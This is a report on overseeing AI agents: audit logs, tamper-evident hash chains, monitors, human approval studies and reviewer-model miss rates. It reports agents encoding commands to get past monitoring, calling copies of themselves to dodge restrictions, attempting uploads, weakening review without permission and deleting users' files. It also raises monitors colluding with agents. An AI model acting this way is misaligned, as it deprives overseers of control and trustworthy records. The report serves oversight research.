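Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, in anything from brief summaries to full detail, so that people can investigate later. Some harms appear slowly, so organisations may have to keep the logs after the agent stops running. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only across many hires.

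These measures reduce users' privacy. If agents take over much of people's work and errands, information about the agents will reveal a lot about their users, and the companies that run the agents will hold it centrally. The measures also work best when a company runs the agent for its users, because it can already see what goes in and out. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on their own hardware can avoid them. Cloud providers could ask large customers for proof of monitoring, and banks could refuse agents without identifiers. But these requirements would give a few companies more control over which agents people can use, and an agent could avoid the identifier check by using a website as a person would. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues called for more research rather than immediate adoption.

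Companies have since built much of the monitoring and logging, at least for coding agents. On identifiers, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has formed a working group on how bots can prove their identity to websites. Under its charter, the group was due to produce its first specifications in April 2026, including one for sharing more information about a bot, much as an agent card would.

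### What a record needs to contain

To trace an action to its place in a plan, a reviewer has to know what the agent did, what led to it and who allowed it. Several recent proposals cover most of this. For each action, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the call the agent proposed, the rules that applied and their verdicts, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had drawn on, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the work. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) includes a field for the person the agent acts for.

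*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. This matters when a company wants to prove that a check took place, because a record written afterwards can describe a refusal or an approval but can't prove that anyone made the decision in time to affect the action.

Adding the agent's plan to these fields gives a record like the following, for the fifty-seventh refund in the invented run:

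| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | 8812 |
| Step and parent step | Step 59, which follows from step 2 |
| Place in the plan | "Refund every customer on the list of matches" |
| Agent and model | Billing agent 3.1, with the exact model version |
| Acting for | The billing manager |
| Instruction | "Refund the customers we charged twice" |
| Tool and arguments | Refund tool: customer 4471, $40, match 57 |
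| Result | Paid, with the processor's reference number |
| Approval | Allowed automatically by rule 12, version 3: refunds of $500 or less |

The parent step needs the most care. In Sharif's format, the parent is the preceding record, so the parent of step 59 would be step 58, a refund to someone else. This preserves the order of events but not their causes. Kuehlewind and Birkholz instead link an action to the record that prompted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* extends such links across agents by giving each record one number for the whole workflow, one for the agent's own task and one for the task that called it.

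Even then, the harness can't always identify what caused a step. The model reads its whole prompt before each call, so software can list everything the model had available but not which part influenced it. The refund company can avoid some of this guesswork by making the payment tool require a match number from the agent's working table, which links each refund call to the match behind it.

The proposals differ over whether to record the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. Without it, reviewers have one less source of evidence about why the agent chose a particular rule, though a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

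### From one refund to the matching rule

Suppose customer 4471 replies to the apology email. She bought the second subscription for her brother, so the company had charged her correctly. An employee opens the record of her refund and works backwards:

1. Step 59 paid her $40 for match 57. A rule allowed the payment automatically because it was below $500, so nobody looked at it.
2. Its parent, step 2, wrote the list of matches. The arguments of that call contain the agent's query, which pairs any two charges with the same customer, amount and day.
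3. The parent of step 2 is the manager's instruction, which mentions customers charged twice but doesn't define a duplicate. The agent therefore introduced the rule at step 2.

The employee can then follow the links forwards from step 2 to find all 140 refunds, and compare them with customer accounts to identify the 12 people with two active subscriptions. Another search finds the 12 emails that need correcting. The company can also search its other runs for the same query, in case the agent used it last month.

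This works only if the record contains full results. The agent deleted its working table at the end of the run, so if the record of step 2 contains only "140 rows written", the pairs of charges are lost. The record also has to keep the run's original history, because the harness may replace parts of that history with summaries in the agent's prompt.

### Why ordinary logs don't explain an action

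Without a trace, the company would still have some logs. The payment processor would list 140 payments, the database would show a table created and later deleted, and the mail server would list 140 messages. None of these logs would connect a payment to the query that led to it.

OpenAI describes the same problem with Codex. Traditional security logs show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect to the network, but security staff still have to work out why. Kuehlewind and Birkholz similarly criticise financial logs, which typically record something like "payment executed" with no clear link to the user's intent, the approvals or the delegation behind it.

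Codex can export much of what is missing, including the user's prompts, decisions on approval requests, the results of tool calls, and each decision to allow or block network traffic. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform.

Separate fields also make a record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the relevant entries. A text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned just that entry. A text search for delegated actions returned 13 entries, again with one relevant. But the researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with a plain log, so a company that already has good search tools would probably gain less.

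### The state of logging standards

A common format would help investigators follow a run across several companies' products. For everyday logging, the main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring tools support. It represents a trace as a set of "spans", each covering one operation and recording the ID of the span that started it, much like the step and parent step described above.

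OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the format to agents, but its status is still "Development". According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by August 21. Companies can use them now but should expect changes.

Default settings can leave the most useful part out of the record. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of code adds OpenTelemetry to a program that uses OpenAI's models, but developers must separately switch on the recording of prompts and answers. With only that line, the refund company would have a record that the model ran, but not the text in which it proposed the matching query.

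Proposals for an audit trail that can serve as evidence, and not just help fix faults, are at an earlier stage. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) is an individual submission to the IETF, a kind of draft that expires after six months unless someone updates it. When it was revised in September, no IETF group had backed it. In May, Kuehlewind had requested a session to form a working group. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), argued that existing logs can't connect what a user wanted with the permissions an agent held and what it did. The request's document history shows that the IETF declined it on July 6.

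Sharif's format is also an individual draft, written partly to meet the European Union's record-keeping rules for high-risk AI. A third draft, IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), covers conversations between users and agents. Companies can therefore borrow from several detailed proposals, but they have no agreed standard for an agent's audit trail.

### How to reveal an altered record

Someone responsible for a bad run may have a reason to edit its record. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, computes the hash of each record like this:

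h(i) = H(h(i − 1), i, record i)

Here H is the hash function, i is the record's position in the log, and h(i − 1) is the hash of the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

Suppose someone edits step 2 of the refund run so that the query appears to exclude gift subscriptions. The hash of step 2 no longer matches the one stored with step 3, so a program that recomputes the chain reports a break. To hide the edit, the person would have to recompute every later hash, which is easy for someone with full control of the log. A complete rewrite like this can only be detected by comparing the log with a hash saved elsewhere, so the company needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a place that person can't change, such as storage that forbids overwriting.

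Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The basic chain revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later record depended on it. Storing a combined hash for every 100 events made those changes detectable too.

They also tested a forked log, in which an operator shows different histories to different people. Each history is consistent on its own, so the researchers could detect the fork only by comparing the histories with hashes published elsewhere. They estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper, but consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

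A hash chain can show that a record hasn't changed since it was written, but not that the record was true or complete. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an attacker who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want users' systems, agents and services to keep separate records. An auditor could then compare the 140 refunds in the payment processor's records with the 140 in the agent's trace. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this approach fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

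Records can also be missing for an ordinary reason. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "shadow agents", which run inside an organisation without being on its register. Other systems may receive only a shared access key from these agents, so nobody can tell which agent acted or who was responsible for it.

### Who sees which part of a run

No single organisation necessarily sees a whole run and all its effects. In the refund example, each party's view would be roughly as follows:

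| Party | What it can see | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription company | The instruction, every tool call and every result, if it stores them | What happens inside the processor's systems |
| Model provider | The text of each request to the model and each reply | Which requests form one run, and what people check afterwards |
| Payment processor | 140 valid refund requests | The instruction and the matching rule |
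| Customer | One refund and one email | That an agent made the decision |

As a model provider, Anthropic can examine a tool call together with its surrounding conversation, but it has no reliable way to link a business customer's separate requests into one run. It also can't always tell whether an action was real. An agent that appears to be trading shares may be in a simulation, and Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts on its platform are tests. Someone at the customer's company may also review the work later without Anthropic seeing that review. But in Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish.

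The subscription company is best placed to keep the full trace because it runs the harness and knows what the manager wanted. But it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing record, so it matters that the processor keeps an independent log.

Sharing a run number would let organisations connect their views of the run, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that an outside service could also learn that a larger workflow exists, roughly how big it is and who took part. They suggest replacing the chain of names with an opaque code whenever a request leaves the company, and keeping the key inside the company.

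### How people review finished runs

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose which runs to read, but it is poor at finding rare problems. If one run in 1,000 contains serious overreach, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has about a 5% chance of seeing one that does. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs.

Automatic triage covers more because a model reads every trace, grades how serious any problem looks, and passes the worst cases to people. OpenAI does this for the coding agents its own staff use. It monitors 99.9% of their traffic, and most of the rest comes from custom or local setups. High-severity cases go to people for review within 30 minutes. When OpenAI described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, which Codex's Auto-review doesn't receive.

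The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get past monitoring, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. In another case, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began replying with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion more than a serious attack. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage or any agent pursuing a goal beyond its task.

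OpenAI's monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported, and others they hadn't. Monitoring therefore finds more problems than waiting for complaints, but the comparison doesn't measure how many both missed. A monitor might also share the agent's blind spots or, if both had goals of their own, cover for it. OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by checking each run with several monitors, including older models.

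Random sampling can help measure what triage misses. If people read 300 random runs that the monitor did not flag and find no problems, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs contain one. This assumes that the readers would recognise a problem.

People then investigate the cases that triage selects. In OpenAI's security team, an investigation may start when software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual. A model gathers the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any blocked network traffic from the Codex logs. It passes its analysis to the security staff, who decide whether the agent behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalation.

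A monitor that read only the refund run would probably rate it as low suspicion, because every payment fits the manager's instruction. A monitor that compared it with other runs might do better. If the same task had produced about 30 refunds in each of the previous six months, this run's 140 would stand out even to someone who knew nothing about gift subscriptions.

### What review afterwards does better

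The agent doesn't have to wait for anyone. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, so recording all 283 calls of the refund run would take about a hundredth of a second. False alarms also do less damage, because a mistaken flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the agent. A company can therefore set its triage to flag more cases than it would be willing to block.

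The reviewer also has more evidence than someone approving a single refund in advance, including the query, all 140 payments and any customer replies.

Records of many runs can reveal patterns that a single run cannot. Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A manager could use such evidence to decide whether to give an agent more freedom. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge success, so the result depends partly on a model's assessment of its own work.

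Review afterwards can also improve the other forms of oversight. Once the company has found the gift subscriptions, it can add a rule or checkpoint that would have caught them. Without the record, it might learn only that one customer received an unexpected refund.

### Privacy, storage and delay

A full trace of the refund run would copy the billing details of at least 140 people to a second place, where an attacker or a curious employee might read them. It would also record how the manager works. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail each reader sees and how many records they can open. For example, an analyst might see only totals, while an investigator might have to give a compelling reason to see identifiable records.

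Sharif's format protects privacy by storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the originals. If someone kept a document, its hash can later prove that it is the one the agent used. But nobody can read a matching rule from its hash, so hashes alone would not have helped the employee who investigated customer 4471.

Encryption is a better compromise for companies that want to diagnose errors. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can be given just those three keys. The protection is weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, because that key unlocks every event in it. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old records but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified after the personal data is gone. The company has to choose how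 long to wait before erasing records, since early deletion protects customers but may destroy evidence of harm that develops slowly.

The storage needed depends mainly on what the company records. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, but their events were mostly synthetic and contained little text. Suppose each step of the refund run adds 2 kilobytes to the prompt. A record that stores only the new text at each step takes up about 0.6 megabytes. One that stores the whole prompt each time takes up about 80 megabytes, because every prompt repeats the earlier steps. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would store about 6 gigabytes a day with the first method and about 800 gigabytes with the second.

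Delay is the most serious objection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts that logs support audits but notes that they can't prevent irreversible effects. Even OpenAI's 30-minute target is slow compared with an agent. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. At two seconds per call, the refund agent would finish in under ten minutes. A company can therefore rely mainly on review afterwards only where it can undo or absorb the harm and reviewers find the faulty step in time.

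The company can gain some of that time by delaying the effects of the agent's work. It could hold the emails in a queue until the next morning and send the refunds to the processor in an overnight batch. The agent would still finish in ten minutes, and a reviewer would have the rest of the day to ask why there were 140 refunds, before any customer received money or an apology.

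## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

A company can hold refunds and emails overnight for review, but once an agent has deleted a live database, review comes too late. The usual safeguard for such actions is to ask a person first, which works only if the person notices what they are approving. In the largest experiment so far, most people did not notice the dangerous action.

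### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the experiment on August 7, 2026, in the post announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a paid coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

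Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused when asked to approve a dangerous command. In a sample this large, chance would move that figure by about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue during the session can explain only part of this, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or they may have read the command and not cared. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap.

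The testers had little reason to care whether a command was dangerous, because one that would wipe out a developer's own work destroys nothing of value in a test environment, and questioning it only slows the session down. Developers would probably refuse more often on their own machines, though nobody has measured the difference. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than they are in everyday work.

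Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its post doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so their refusals are hard to interpret. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers did the same, a 17% refusal rate means some of them recognised the danger, but a 5% rate is barely above their usual one.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, also found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an agent worked against them.

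### Why people did better in other experiments

In Yan's scripted day of errands, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of unsafe requests with the shortest prompt and 76% with the best one. Anthropic's testers did much worse, and several differences could explain why.

The most obvious difference between the studies is how often dangerous requests came up. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. Someone who has just refused to let an assistant announce their travels publicly will look harder at the next request. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt, in some cases after dozens of ordinary ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they want future studies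 to vary how often violations occur.

Yan's participants also had only one task, supervising the assistant, and the study took about 11 minutes, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding session. Before the scripted day began, Yan's participants had answered eight questions about what an assistant should do freely, ask about or never do, so they had just been thinking about limits.

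The prompts were also easier to understand. Nobody needs technical knowledge to judge "buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but even a programmer can find a shell command hard to read.

Finally, the two experiments measured different things. Overreach in Yan's study didn't have to be dangerous, so a participant could block an action just because they didn't want to pay for a lounge pass. Among participants asked to approve each action, only 21% allowed the public post about their travels. They blocked 60% of overreach, or 68% without the call to the airport, which most of them allowed. Even so, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% let it read their private messages.

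No experiment has separated these explanations. Real agent work is probably closer to Anthropic's set-up in that dangerous prompts are rare and the person usually has something else to finish, which is a reason to take the 13.6% seriously despite its source. But none of these experiments reproduced the consequences of real work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts for individual actions, up from an earlier figure of 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite. Since most actions are safe, even careful reviewers would approve nearly everything. The approval rate is therefore little evidence of whether users notice dangerous actions.

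Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, m the miss rate, and f the share of harmless actions that the user refuses for any reason. Then

approval rate = d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

Suppose 2 in every 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous actions. A careful user refuses both, along with 28 harmless prompts that don't suit the task, and so approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but has about a 94% chance of approving both dangerous actions. If the share of harmless prompts refused stays the same, going from a reviewer who catches every danger to one who misses them all raises the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The overall approval rate is therefore almost no help in estimating the share of dangerous actions that users miss, and neither is the 39% rejection rate for plans, since people may reject plans for reasons unrelated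 to danger.

Changes in one person's behaviour over time are more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of agents' pull requests didn't shrink, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

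Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved. The drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right either, because reviewers usually say less about changes they approve than about changes they send back. The reviewers were also looking at finished code, which they could reject at leisure, while an approval prompt interrupts work in progress.

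Reports of damage show that human review does fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without a prompt, sometimes because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. These reports can't be used to calculate how often people miss dangerous actions, because people have little reason to report the dangerous commands they refused.

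### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. They recruited through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific in August and September 2026, and received 583 submissions. They discarded about two-thirds as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspicious, which left 203 developers from 25 countries.

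64% said they often did this for at least one kind of action. The share was highest for using the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). The group's most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Many developers therefore rely on prompts that they or their colleagues may not read closely.

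Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An action can do harm that never appears in the code. For example, an agent can send a password to an outside server while writing a flawless function. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

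Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear more such stories and approve more actions. One possible explanation, which the survey can't test, is that informed developers watch the agent work instead of studying its approval requests.

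Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful, but the result fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that fuller prompts led to fewer unsafe approvals.

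Salerno and colleagues asked a separate group of practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. One interviewee noticed and questioned an agent's request to delete the computer's entire C drive.

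Reading selectively is sensible when attention is limited, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, like a mistaken $40 refund or the file of invoice rows sent to the auditor. Anthropic's result is more worrying because most testers approved a command that was supposed to look dangerous.

A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had stopped caring about requests that resembled earlier ones, and another, with a deadline three hours away, skipped reading altogether. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice or admit that their attention has slipped.

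A laboratory study gives some support to that suspicion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't catch. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. People usually don't know when they have missed a problem, so surveys like these probably understate how many they miss.

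Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more watchful, and their results suggest it may, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and participants did about equally well overall before and after seeing a failure (39% and 40%).

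### Disagreement over what counts as risky

Measuring a miss rate requires deciding which actions are dangerous, and people disagree about that. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer, but only 23% ruled out deletion altogether. Their answers also depended on the circumstances, with 82% more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment.

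Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure how much reviewers disagree. He assembled 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many borderline and disguised cases, and had an AI model label them as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, no human reviewers took part, and the model's instructions gave each role a different attitude to risk, which would itself produce some disagreement.

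This affects how comparable the experiments are. Anthropic used commands it considered clearly dangerous, while Yan judged overreach against the assigned task. Neither standard covers borderline requests that developers disagree about, such as installing an unfamiliar package. An organisation that wants to know its own miss rate first has to decide who settles such cases.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

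If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan built a simulation to explore this possibility. A model gives each of the 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a simulated person, whose chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)}

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review C. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

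Dangerous actions can get through in two ways: the scoring model lets them run, or the tired reviewer approves them. Lowering the threshold reduces the danger that goes through automatically, but sends the reviewer more work. Turan tried different thresholds for three capacities:

| Capacity (reviews before tiring) | Safest share of actions to send to the person | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if every action goes to the person |
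|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's own labels class 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. With a capacity of 25, about 35 dangerous actions get through when the reviewer sees 64% of all actions, and about 47 when the reviewer sees everything. The extra 45 reviews are of actions that the scoring model rated less risky. These reviews catch some dangerous actions, but they tire the reviewer, who then misses even more among the other actions.

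No real people reviewed anything in this simulation. Turan acknowledges that the shape of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. If r stayed at 100%, sending everything to the person would be safest. The simulation therefore shows that extra prompts can do net harm if attention declines in roughly this way, but it is not evidence that real reviewers' attention does so.

Sending two-thirds of actions to a person is also not a sensible target for real agents. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, and the best share to send is probably far lower where nearly every action is harmless. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas a real one might after lunch or a night's sleep.

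Anthropic's experiment suggests a starting point far below 100%. Its testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on, and about 70% fewer after 50 or more prompts. That proportional decline is between those of Turan's reviewers with capacities of 10 and 25 at the 50th review. The low starting point matters more for design, because if people catch only 17% when they are fresh, cutting the number of prompts can't make approval reliable on its own. The prompts would also have to show the danger more clearly, or the people answering them would need more reason to look.

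### What a field trial would have to measure

In a convincing trial, researchers with no product to sell would follow people doing their own work, with their own files and deadlines, for weeks instead of minutes. They could borrow Anthropic's method of replacing an approval prompt's text with a dangerous command that never runs. Each person would see several such prompts, rarely and at random moments, so the researchers could compare how the same person responds when fresh and when tired.

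The trial should also vary the number of ordinary prompts at random. If one group answers five a day and another answers 100, comparing how often they refuse the dangerous actions would show whether the volume of prompts causes people to miss danger. Researchers could use the same data to estimate r(ℓ) from real people, which Turan names as the next step in his work. The trial would have to count refusals of harmless actions too, because otherwise a group that refuses everything would appear to have perfect judgement.

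Organisations can look for warning signs without planting test actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while people approve just as much, whether review time fails to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. Any of these could also mean the agent has improved, so an organisation would need to compare them with what happened after the approvals.

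Participants would have to agree to the planted prompts, and knowing about them could make people more alert than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that this effect might fade quickly. The trial could check this by comparing the first week with the last. If the effect didn't fade, an organisation could keep planting prompts as a safeguard.

If people who saw five approval prompts a day refused most of the dangerous commands and people who saw 100 refused few, organisations could rely on human approval for a small number of serious actions. If both groups missed most of the dangerous commands even with their own work at stake, approval prompts would do little more than record who approved each command.

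## How often do model reviewers miss dangerous actions?

In the experiment where professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Miss rates in other tests of reviewer models range from under 1% to 93%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each test counts as dangerous and in how much the reviewer knows about what the user allowed.

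### The first auto mode test

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, when the reviewer was the model Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overreach | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
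|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also more than doubled the misses on real overreach and tripled the misses on data leaks.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is an imprecise estimate because it is based on nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% interval for the share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

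The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also find harder to spot.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, rather than how dangerous it was. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. The reviewer could also mistake approval of an earlier, similar action for permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm, probably because a reviewer that requires explicit permission for every step will also refuse work the user plainly wanted.

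### Why most refusals are false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds low, but almost everything an agent does is harmless. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

share of refusals that are correct = d × (1 − m) / {d × (1 − m) + (1 − d) × f}

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, a reviewer with Anthropic's March error rates would block, on average, 0.83 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about 2% of the actions it blocks would be dangerous. Halving the miss rate would hardly change this. For half of the blocked actions to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall nearly fiftyfold, to about 0.008%.

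If every refusal went to a person, that person would overrule about 49 in 50 and would soon expect the next refused action to be harmless too. Auto mode therefore returns a refusal to the agent first and calls a person only after several. Repeated refusals are much stronger evidence of danger than a single one. If false alarms were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all trigger one about once in 16 million times. But false alarms cluster, because an agent often retries something similar, so the true rate must be much higher.

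The rate of 1 dangerous action in 10,000 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce used a model to grade real coding sessions. In 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset, Transluce found that agents had severely weakened monitoring or review without permission, for instance by merging code into a project's main version without authorisation. If every session contained 200 actions, and each flagged session included one bad action, about 1 action in 10,000 would be bad. Counting other kinds of overreach would raise that figure. But the rate was 0.0% in 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, so it varies between workplaces. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one refusal in six would be correct.

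False alarms alone could explain why about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a refusal, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the reviewer is useful. By the same arithmetic, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing a refusal if the false-alarm rate is 0.4%.

### The August results

By August 2026, Anthropic had four more sets of results. In the largest, the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, so the miss rate on borderline actions is probably higher. It also published no new false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement since March came from better judgement and how much from greater strictness.

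Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved. Having a tester check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

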